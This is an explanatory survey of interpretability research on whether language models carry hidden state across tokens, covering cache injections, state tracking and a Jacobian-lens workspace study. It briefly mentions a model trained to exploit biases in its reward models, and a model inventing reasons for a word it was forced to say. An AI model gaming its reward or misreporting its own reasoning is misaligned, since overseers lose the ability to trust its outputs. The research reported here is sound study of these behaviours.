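Researchers can test whether later steps use stored vectors by changing the vectors but not the text. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* did this in one experiment. Researchers forced Claude models to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models typically called it an accident. When the researchers added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the forced answer, Claude Opus 4.1 was less likely to call the word an accident, and in some cases it made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the vector after the answer had no similar effect. The text was the same each time, so the model's later reply depended on vectors from before the forced answer.

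Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, built a larger experiment on this principle. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and made vectors for nine concepts, including bread, fear and programming, by comparing its activations on prompts about each concept with its activations on neutral prompts. Each trial went like this:

1. The researchers gave the model a fixed opening message and a fixed reply, and added a concept's vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model computed the cache for both.
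2. They stopped adding the vector.
3. They appended a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, followed by the start of an answer, "The answer is".
4. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

The text was identical with and without the injection, and the model had generated none of it. Any difference in the answer had to come through the keys and values of the first two messages.

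When the model had only an accurate description of the procedure, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the opening message also included a document that explained how information moves through the cache and quoted the abstract of Anthropic's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. These are averages over the nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

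Two controls tested whether the injection simply makes the model say "yes" more often or disturbs it in some general way. On factual questions with obvious answers, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions about injected thoughts, random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. The controls were less clean for factual questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The injection changed the probability of "yes" on these by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it affected them more than the questions about injected thoughts.

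Researchers could tell which concept had been injected, which is better evidence that something specific lasted. They asked the model to pick the concept by number from a shuffled list, then read its choice from intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring step to an earlier vector. With the accurate description, the choice carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept without the document and 1.05 bits with it, where perfect identification would give 3.17 bits. The best of 24 prompts raised this to 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified cats or bread.

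Those figures come from layer 62. The signal fell sharply in the last few layers, both for the choice of concept and for "yes", so the model's actual answers reflect only part of the information that had survived. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including training that discourages claims of self-awareness, but did not test them.

The answers also depended on the prompt, for reasons nobody has explained. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed salient gave 68% to 84% accuracy (chance is 50%), and accuracy was highest when the prompt included meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that its weights had been fine-tuned worked about as well as giving it the accurate description. In Qwen2.5-72B, the accurate description and the document together gave 88.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model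 then answered "yes" 97% of the time when there was no injection.

In a forum post about their results, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues conclude that Transformers are "stateful within a conversation". They acknowledge that software can recompute the cache but argue that this makes no difference to the model. That is right for ordinary text. In this experiment, though, rerunning the text without the injection would have produced a cache without the concept. Later steps used information in the stored vectors that the text did not determine, which is good evidence that the cache can affect later steps independently of the text. It does not show that a model without an injection ever stores anything that rerunning the text wouldn't reproduce, and the model can't do so, because the forward pass is deterministic.

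### Detecting a disturbance without naming it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, question whether models have access to the content of an injected thought. They tested 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Across layers, Qwen3 reported an injected thought in at most 53.9% of coherent responses and named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The guesses had little to do with the injected concept, which suggests that the models detected an anomaly and then guessed a common word.

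In most trials the injection continued while the model answered, so the model could have named the concept correctly just because it was being pushed towards that word. In one experiment with Qwen3, the injection stopped at the end of the user's message. Detection stayed about the same, but mentions of the right concept fell steeply for injections in the middle and later layers. The information the model used to detect the disturbance had therefore lasted in the cache, but much of what it used to name the concept apparently had not, or at least not in a form that reached its answer.

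Lederman and Mahowald accept that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found information about specific concepts in the cache, and call the persistence striking. They object that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them as its own earlier thoughts, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede. The dispute matters much more for claims about introspection than for claims about state, which require only that the information lasts and affects later output.

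Detection itself is fragile. At one of the settings where the main test worked well, Qwen3 also said in 29% of injection trials that it felt as though it had hands. An independent researcher who repeated Anthropic's original test on Llama 3.1 405B got no successes in 400 trials. To succeed, a model had to give a coherent answer that reported the injection and identified the concept before the model's own words could have given it away. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time. At low injection strengths, Llama wrote normally and didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of gibberish.

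This failure conflicts with the positive results in the same model less than it seems to. Lederman and Mahowald counted detection without correct naming, and found it in 4.3% to 31.7% of Llama's coherent responses, depending on the layer. The failed replication used only two concepts and an 8-bit version of the model. Injection also continued during the answer, as in Anthropic's experiment, so even a success would not have shown that anything lasted in the cache.

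### Carrying a value or deriving it again

A later step can obtain a value by carrying or by re-derivation. Suppose a text says that Anna has three sons and two daughters, and a later sentence depends on how many children she has. With carrying, the model works out 5 at the word "daughters" and stores it there for later positions to read. If the model re-derives the value instead, later positions read the 3 and the 2 and add them up again. The model could also carry some partial results and derive the rest.

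Carrying the total forward and recomputing it from the 3 and the 2 both give 5, so finding a representation of 5 at many positions does not show which method the model used. A researcher could test this by changing the stored 5 and leaving the 3 and the 2 alone. If later positions carry the total forward, their representation of it should change too. The cache-injection experiments work similarly. Nothing in the text indicated the injected concept, so later steps must have got it from the altered vectors.

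Experiments in which a model holds a concept in mind are much weaker evidence that models carry state forward to later steps. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* asked Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' activations over the tokens of the sentence resembled the vector for "aquariums" more closely than when they were told not to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase had a much smaller effect or none.

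A later replication extended the test to 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the word more strongly than the baseline when told to think about it, and the gap between "think" and "don't think" showed no clear trend with model size. In the largest Qwen3 models, the representation grew stronger in the middle layers and returned to the baseline by the last layer. The Qwen and Gemma models still gave the correct sentence a high probability, so representing the word hardly interfered with the writing.

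But the word "aquariums" is in the prompt, and attention can fetch it again at every token. In one proposed mechanism, the instruction marks certain tokens as worth attending to, and each new position then retrieves the concept from them. The effect appears in a model with 0.3 billion parameters, which fits a mechanism this simple. Number-guessing games avoid this problem because the model never writes down its choice, so there is no word to fetch.

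### Beliefs that match a recurrent update

Some of the neatest evidence about what Transformers represent at each position comes from artificial data. A 2024 post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, considers sources that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The simplest example emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. If an observer starts watching at a random point and sees a 1, the chances are 2/3 that it was the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it was the random bit, because the random bit is 1 only half the time. If the next token is also a 1, the source must have just emitted its random bit, and the token after that will be 0.

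These probabilities are called a belief state. Writing $b_t(k)$ for the probability that the source is in state $k$ after token $x_t$, the observer updates them like this:

$$b_t(k) \propto \sum_j b_{t-1}(j)\,P(x_t, k \mid j)$$

where $P(x_t, k \mid j)$ is the chance that a source in state $j$ emits $x_t$ and moves to $k$. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new token, so this is an instance of the recurrent rule $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$.

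The researchers trained a Transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers on a harder source with three hidden states. The source's possible belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from the residual stream to the three probabilities in each belief state reproduced the fractal closely. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the fitting method.

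The researchers note in the post that they did not test whether the Transformer updates a belief from token to token. For the vectors they examined, the architecture rules out doing so directly. They read the beliefs after the last layer, and the model computes no keys or values from vectors there, so the belief at one position can't be an input to the belief at the next. The model has to compute each belief from tokens and any partial results stored by lower layers. In other experiments, the researchers found beliefs spread over earlier layers, where later positions could read some of them.

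In a small follow-up experiment, another researcher tested what happens when part of a belief becomes useless. The researcher added a "coin" to the source, and the coin's outcome affected the tokens only for a while. The outcome remained readable in the residual stream long after it stopped mattering. Removing it then didn't affect the model's predictions, but removing it while it still mattered made them much worse.

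The researcher expected a narrower residual stream to force the model to drop the useless outcome, but with one coin it didn't. This is probably because attention could recover the outcome from the context at each position, so the model didn't have to rely on the narrow stream to remember it. That explanation is still a conjecture, and the researcher proposes repeating the experiment with a recurrent model, which can't look back at the text. With many coins, narrower models did lose information about old ones, starting with the oldest. Either way, an outcome readable at position 200 was not necessarily carried over from position 199.

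### Whether emotion representations last

Similar questions arise in much larger models about representations that seem more like moods. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging its activations over stories about characters feeling each emotion. These vectors affect behaviour. For instance, adding the "hostile" vector at the words describing an activity made the model less likely to choose it.

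A sad person usually stays sad for a while, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that a model playing a character keeps the character's emotion active throughout. The emotion vectors were "local", meaning that they reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the current phrase or the one about to come. They tended to follow the user's emotions on the user's words and the assistant's emotions on the reply.

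The clearest example comes from 16 scenarios in which a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned both again. When a person came up again, the vector for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and became stronger in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. The model retrieved the emotion when the text returned to the person, rather than keeping it active throughout.

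Other results look more like persistence. In two versions of a prompt, a user said that things in their marriage had been "hard" or "good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers barely differed over the shared words. In late layers, the difference in the "happy" vector peaked at "throwing", near the start of the shared text, and persisted at a low level after that. It was also pronounced just before the assistant's reply. In another test, the emotion vectors just before the reply predicted the emotions in its first 20 tokens with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the vectors at the end of the user's message. That test used only eight prompts, and neither result shows whether the model carries an emotion forward or forms it again at each token by attending to the same earlier words.

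Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting signal. They wrote dialogues in which a speaker had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to recognise the emotion from activations anywhere in the speaker's turn. On held-out dialogues of the same kinds, it chose correctly among 15 emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. It failed on ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. This suggests that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues infer that if the model keeps a character's emotion throughout, it does so in a form that linear methods miss, or in keys and values from which attention can recall the emotion when needed.

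## Updating a hidden quantity in a network of fixed depth

Attention can recall a character's emotion from the cache as long as nothing has changed it since the text expressed it. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this easy case with the latch problem, a test from the 1990s in which a network has to pick up one piece of information early in a sequence and keep it over a long gap. Recurrent networks of the time struggled with this, but it is trivial for a Transformer because one attention layer can reach any earlier position. A quantity that keeps changing is harder, because its current value may not be anywhere in the cache. For example, if somebody hides a ball under one of three cups and shuffles the cups, looking up where the ball started does not tell you where it is now.

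### One layer higher with each update

Suppose a model follows the recurrent rule $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ literally, applying one update at each position. Layer 1 computes $s_1$ at the first position. The lowest keys and values that can contain this result are those of layer 2, so layer 2 is the first that can combine it with $x_2$ at the next position. Layer 3 is then the first that can read $s_2$, and so on. If $\ell_t$ is the layer that produces $s_t$,

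$$\ell_t \ge \ell_{t-1} + 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \ell_t \ge t.$$

A model with 32 layers can make at most 32 updates this way, and fewer if each update takes more than one layer. Running the same layers several times before each token makes the network deeper, but Mozer and colleagues point out that this only raises the limit without removing it.

Updates can fail long before the network runs out of layers, because the lower layers at the next token cannot read a result that first appears in a higher layer. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, a user told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When the user asked about footwear, the model took "bank" to mean a river bank, but when the user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, it said this was highly likely. Newer models make this mistake much less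 often.

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, looked for the cause of such errors inside models including Gemma 2 9B. They used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts an internal vector into a different prompt so that the model describes the vector in words. The vector at "bank" mixed both meanings in the shallow layers and settled on the river only in deeper ones. Mozer and colleagues draw this as happening in the sixth layer, which would leave the first five layers at every later token with only the ambiguous version. *Racing Thoughts* describes the result as a race. The model is more likely to answer wrongly if the question's tokens take information from "bank" before its meaning has settled, and changes to the vector at "bank" after a critical window of layers come too late to affect the answer.

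These experiments are evidence that models make mistakes because early layers can't use results computed in later layers. They don't show how common these mistakes are, since the researchers chose prompts that each model got right about half the time.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate name (here John Lennon) became readable at around layer 8 on average, and the final answer at around layer 17. The later layers may no longer have access to the knowledge that the second step requires. To test this, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one at the same position and let the forward pass continue, so that the model ran the layers in between a second time. For up to 66% of the questions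 that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Choosing the best pair of layers for each question required knowing the answer, so the result is more useful as evidence about the cause of the errors than as a way to fix them.

### Combining updates in groups

The depth argument assumes that a model must know the old value before it can apply the next update. Often it can instead work out what a group of updates does to any starting value, and then combine the groups. Take three cups, A, B and C, and eight swaps:

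| Swap | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C |
| 1 | left, middle | B A C |
| 2 | middle, right | B C A |
| 3 | left, right | A C B |
| 4 | left, middle | C A B |
| 5 | middle, right | C B A |
| 6 | left, middle | B C A |
| 7 | left, right | A C B |
| 8 | left, middle | C A B |

Following the table takes eight rounds, because each swap acts on the order that the previous one left. Combining neighbours takes three:

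1. Work out all four pairs at once. Swaps 1 and 2 together move every cup one place to the left, with the leftmost going round to the right end. Swaps 3 and 4 do the same, and so do swaps 7 and 8. Swaps 5 and 6 move every cup one place to the right.
2. Combine the pairs. Two moves to the left amount to one move to the right, so that is the effect of swaps 1 to 4. Swaps 5 to 8 cancel out.
3. Combine the halves. The eight swaps together move every cup one place to the right, which turns A B C into C A B.

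Each round doubles the number of swaps a group covers, so $n$ updates need about $\log_2 n$ rounds. A hundred updates need 7 rounds, and a million need 20. A Transformer can in principle run each round in one layer. At the eighth swap, for example, layer 1 combines swaps 7 and 8. Layer 2 adds the result for swaps 5 and 6, stored at position 6, and layer 3 adds the result for swaps 1 to 4, stored at position 4.

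This method uses partial results from the cache, but it never uses the order after swap 7 to find the order after swap 8. The model can give the right order at every position without updating a stored order.

Grouping works only if the combined effect of a group of updates can be described compactly. Three cups have only 6 possible rearrangements, and five have 120. If each update instead squared a number and added the input, the formula for $n$ updates would contain the starting number raised to the power $2^n$. Other processes are easier to track than the cups. The number of people in a room depends only on how many have entered and left, not on the order. One attention layer could in principle compute this number by averaging over all the reports.

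Mozer and colleagues accept that grouping weakens the depth argument. They cite Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough to follow $n$ updates of any process with a fixed, finite set of states. They reply that the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### The methods that trained models learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied what models actually learn in training. In their task, each input token stands for a rearrangement of three or five objects, and after each one the model has to give the resulting order. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for each number of objects and fine-tuned small models on them, mainly Pythia-160M. That model has 12 layers, so it could follow only the first 12 rearrangements if each update took one layer,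 but it learned to follow all 100.

The researchers used two tests to distinguish between the methods a model might be using. One was probing, in which they trained a simple linear classifier to read the current order from a single vector. Applying the rearrangements one by one would make the order readable at one more position with each layer, while combining them in groups would double the number of readable positions with each layer. The measured growth was much closer to doubling.

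The other was patching, which used two sequences that differed only in their first rearrangement and therefore ended in different orders. While the model processed one sequence, the researchers replaced its vectors at a single layer, from the start up to some position, with those from the other, and checked which final order the model predicted. Replacing a short stretch was enough to change the prediction at the bottom of the network, but the stretch had to be longer higher up, because the effect of the first rearrangement had by then moved to later positions. The necessary stretch grew exponentially from layer to layer, whereas it would have grown by one position per layer if the model had applied the rearrangements one at a time.

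All this fits the method in the cup example, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. Some models learned a variant that first takes a shortcut by working out parity, which is whether the rearrangements so far amount to an even or an odd number of swaps. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, and the model then finds the right one among the rest by grouping. In these models, a probe could read parity from early layers, whereas in the purely associative ones it could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. Patching the middle layers of a model that used the parity shortcut tended to produce an order with the wrong parity, because the final position had already received the parity of the original sequence.

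The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. Purely associative models usually handled long sequences better, but accuracy in both groups dropped steeply beyond a certain length. Twelve doublings would cover 4,096 rearrangements, so the models probably didn't run out of layers. More likely, they had learned a procedure fitted to the lengths they trained on. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule out a method but can't prove that a model uses exactly the one they describe.

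These were small models trained for one task. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave general-purpose models a story in which three people standing in a line swapped places. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4o gave the relative position of two people correctly at least 96% of the time after one to ten swaps. Llama 3 70B fell from 82% after one swap to 54% after two, about as good as guessing. Both models are now old. We also can't tell GPT-4o's method from its success, since ten swaps need only four rounds of grouping.

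### An unwritten login state

In a 2026 experiment, researchers looked for a changing state inside a pretrained model that had no special training for the task. They simulated about 4,000 sessions in which an agent used a login page, and ran the transcripts through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count. A session is always in one of six states: logged in, locked, rule broken, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. The transcripts contain no labels for the state, and the third failed login produces the same error message as the first two. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the state 88.6% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common one.

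The 20% baseline makes the probe's result look stronger than it is, because a classifier that saw only the words of the transcript scored 76.9%. The results are more convincing for cases where the same events in a different order would have led to a different state. In those cases, the probe scored 80.8% and the word-based classifier scored 53%. No method that ignores order could have exceeded 60.4%, so the activations did reflect the order of events.

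They apparently did not reflect a count. In the cases where order mattered, the probe correctly distinguished "two failures" from "locked" only 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better than chance. Adding the rules to the prompt raised this to just 56%. The depth limit can't explain the result, since counting to three takes very few updates. The researchers conclude that the model never stored the count, but a linear probe can't establish this, because the count might be stored in a form the probe can't read. They do have some further evidence, since two new probes trained on separate halves of the data agreed on only 34% of the original probe's errors. The errors therefore probably didn't come from a definite but wrong count.

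The probe's output also drifted over time, with "two failures" correctly identified 82% of the time right after a failed login but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when the output was mostly "locked". The researchers take this to mean that the model's confidence in a lockout increases as time passes. It could equally be that long uneventful stretches were more common after lockouts in the simulated sessions and that the probe learned this correlation.

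The researchers read the activations but did not alter them, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the state. It also does not show that the state lasts, because the model could derive it again from the transcript at each position. Both limits also apply to the belief states that *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports reading from Qwen3.5-9B.

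### Writing the value down

Since written tokens enter at the bottom layer, a model can get around the depth limit by writing intermediate results as text, such as "B A C" after the first swap. Each update then needs only the last written order and one new swap, so the number of updates can grow with the length of the text. Each written token requires at least one extra forward pass. Mozer and colleagues consider writing out intermediate results a reasonable way to do calculus but "a cop out" for things people do without thinking, such as remembering which kind of bank a story is about.

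Writing the value down also moves it out of the network. The written value survives if the software deletes the cache, and a person can read or change it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied how much a model's actions depend on such text. Their agent had to archive the unlocked files in a small file system without touching the locked ones. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had switched, but not whether it was now on or off. The full history of events stayed in the prompt, so the agent could always have worked out which files were locked.

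When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file. When it reasoned in writing before each action, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%. Each episode contained only three of these announcements, so the model is unlikely to have run out of layers. Written reasoning evidently helps with updates that the network has enough depth to make but often gets wrong.

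The benefit depended on the content of the reasoning, since filler of the same length did not produce it. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on the inserted text even though its own history contradicted it. This is good evidence that the written value, rather than some hidden copy, controlled the action. However, an accurate table of every lock was not a substitute for the model's own reasoning, so having the right value somewhere in the text is not enough.

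Old notes also caused errors, because writing a new value doesn't remove the old one from the text. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 of these cases when the researchers removed its notes and in 31 when they kept them. With the notes kept, fresh reasoning reduced the number from 31 to 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had also switched earlier, and labelling the announcements by position roughly halved the errors. This suggests that the model had been confusing one event with another.

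Keeping the model's earlier reasoning sometimes helped. In longer episodes of sixteen turns, keeping all of it cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned afresh at each turn.

### Recurrent models with the same limit

A recurrent layer passes its state directly to the same layer at the next position, so the state does not have to climb. It would be natural to assume that any model with such a layer can track state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that this is wrong for two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba. Both are state-space models, whose layers update a stored vector $h$ like this:

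$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

Unrolling the rule turns it into a sum over all earlier inputs, each multiplied by a product of $A$ matrices:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \left(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

In S4, $A$ is the same at every step. In Mamba, it depends on the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each component of the state by a separate number. A computer can work out either kind of product in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the sequence is. That makes these models fast to train, but it also means that the recurrence adds no real sequential depth. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, whereas the result of a series of swaps can depend on their order. Swapping left and middle and then middle and right turns A B C into B C A, while the reverse order gives C A B.

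S4 and Mamba belong to the same complexity class as Transformers, TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects lies outside TC⁰ if, as most complexity theorists believe, TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, which allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof also assumes a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, though *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* later reached the same conclusion with much higher precision.

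Experimental results were consistent with the proof. Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers each kind of model needed to track rearrangements of five objects with over 90% accuracy. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer. A classic recurrent network needed one layer at every length, as did a modified state-space model whose full matrix $A$ depends on the input. But Transformers, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers for longer sequences on an easier problem within TC⁰, so difficulty in training accounts for part of the gap.

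Later work traced the problem to what the update can do to the stored state. A light switch is the simplest case. If 1 means on and −1 means off, flipping the switch multiplies the state by −1, and an update that can only multiply by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot do that. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give the equivalent for swaps. DeltaNet, a more recent recurrent design, multiplies its state by $I - \beta k k^\top$, where $k$ is a vector of length 1. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, setting $\beta$ to 1 or 2 gives

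$$I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix replaces two stored values with their average and so destroys the difference between them. The second swaps the two values. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all use versions of the update that don't allow the second matrix.

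The paper tested the difference on short programs that repeatedly reassign five variables. A recurrent model that could swap values was nearly perfect at every length tested. With the restricted update, the model got 22% right after 128 reassignments, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A standard Transformer's accuracy also fell quickly as the programs got longer. Both recurrent models rewrote a stored state of fixed size at every step, but only the one that could swap values could use that state to track the variables.

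A suitable update rule does not guarantee better language modelling. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) extended the recurrent layer used in Kimi Linear so that a single layer can, in theory, track every rearrangement of four objects. Their version did about as well as the original in ordinary language modelling.

Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained recurrent models that could provably represent the five-object task. They were perfect on sequences of 32 steps, but their median accuracy fell to 0.20 by step 512. When Howe removed the term that adds each input to the state ($B_i x_i$ in the formula above), so that inputs could only transform what was already stored, the median rose to 1.00. A language model could hardly drop that term entirely, because recurrent layers use it to store new information.

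## The workspace: which concepts are active, and how long they last

A KV cache or a recurrent state can store a lot of information that doesn't affect the next few words. Workspace state is the part the model is actively using, and the spider experiment showed a model using one concept this way within a single forward pass. Other experiments from 2026 give evidence about how many concepts can be active together, how long they stay active and what clears them.

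The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain why people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, largely in isolation from each other. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to these processes so that the person can talk about it and reason with it. The workspace can hold only a little at a time, so items compete to enter. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later proposed that neurons with long-range connections form this workspace, and that loops between brain regions amplify an item and keep it active. A Transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, so anything in it that resembles a workspace must work without them.

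### Finding the concepts a model could put into words

People can usually report what is in their workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic started from this observation and looked for internal vectors that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. This changes the final-layer vector at the same position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For a small enough change, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes the effect. In any one text, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to need the concept for. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over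 positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a vector with this "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, normalise the result and apply $W_U$, the matrix that turns final-layer vectors into vocabulary scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

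The highest-scoring words are those that the vector, on average, disposes the model to say. Leaving out $J_\ell$ would give the logit lens, which works well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones. The average includes effects on later tokens, but only up to 127 tokens ahead. A high score for "spider" means that the vector disposes the model to say "spider" at some point, not that the concept will still be active at any particular later token.

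Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one vocabulary token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all weighted sums of $k$ J-lens vectors, where the weights are nonnegative and $k$ is small, usually no more than 25.

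The limit on how many vectors can be added determines which points the sums can reach. For example, if three arrows in a plane point 120 degrees apart and can be stretched or shrunk, sums of two arrows can reach any point in the plane, but a single arrow can reach only points along its own direction. The J-space component of an activation is the permitted sum closest to that activation.

This component explains at most about 10% of the variance in the model's activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer that reproduces the lens on a small open-weight model, rightly warns against reading this as a tenth of the model's dimensions or information.

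### What the model uses these concepts for

The J-space component has a much larger effect on reasoning than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider and replaced the unspoken intermediate concept with another of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then gave the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time. The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 16 kinds of question, the method worked in only 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 about countries and none of 48 about numbers.

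They also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero, while accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

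A quantity can affect what a model writes without entering the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have had some measure of line length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. A search for a running count or other changing value therefore has to look outside the workspace as well.

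### The layers where concepts last

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by their depth in the network. Before about layer 38, the lens gives mostly noise. After about layer 92, it gives the word the model is about to write. To measure how long concepts last in the layers between, they took the top word in the lens at each position and checked how often the same word was on top a given number of tokens later. They compared this rate with the rate after shuffling the positions.

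In the early layers, the top word recurred at nearby tokens hardly more often than by chance. The rate rose sharply at around layer 38, peaked in the middle layers and fell back towards chance near the end. So in the middle layers, the same concept often ranks highest across several neighbouring tokens, even as the words being read or written change.

An experiment that did not depend on the lens found the same lower boundary. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the internal vector at that position shifted gradually as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to the vector for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This makes it less likely that the boundary is an artefact of the lens.

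The recurrence of a top word is weaker evidence of persistence than it looks, because neighbouring tokens have nearly the same context, and a model that re-derived its main concept at every token would also keep producing the same one. Some concepts recur even when nothing in the context suggests them. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of replies to unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. That model did not need to carry anything over from earlier tokens, because its weights produced the concepts each time.

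Active concepts can also come and go within a word or two. The researchers asked a model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals. Words for both appeared at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", but neither appeared at "on", two tokens later. When they replaced the farm animals with a sum to work out silently, fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on".

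Over many trials, two concepts were active at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A concept and a calculated answer were active together much less often, at a rate of 0.09 against 0.29 in a shuffled control. The answer still reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the only task. If a concept had to stay active at every token to persist, these interruptions should have lowered the answer's rate more.

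### Twenty-five vectors, but far fewer ideas

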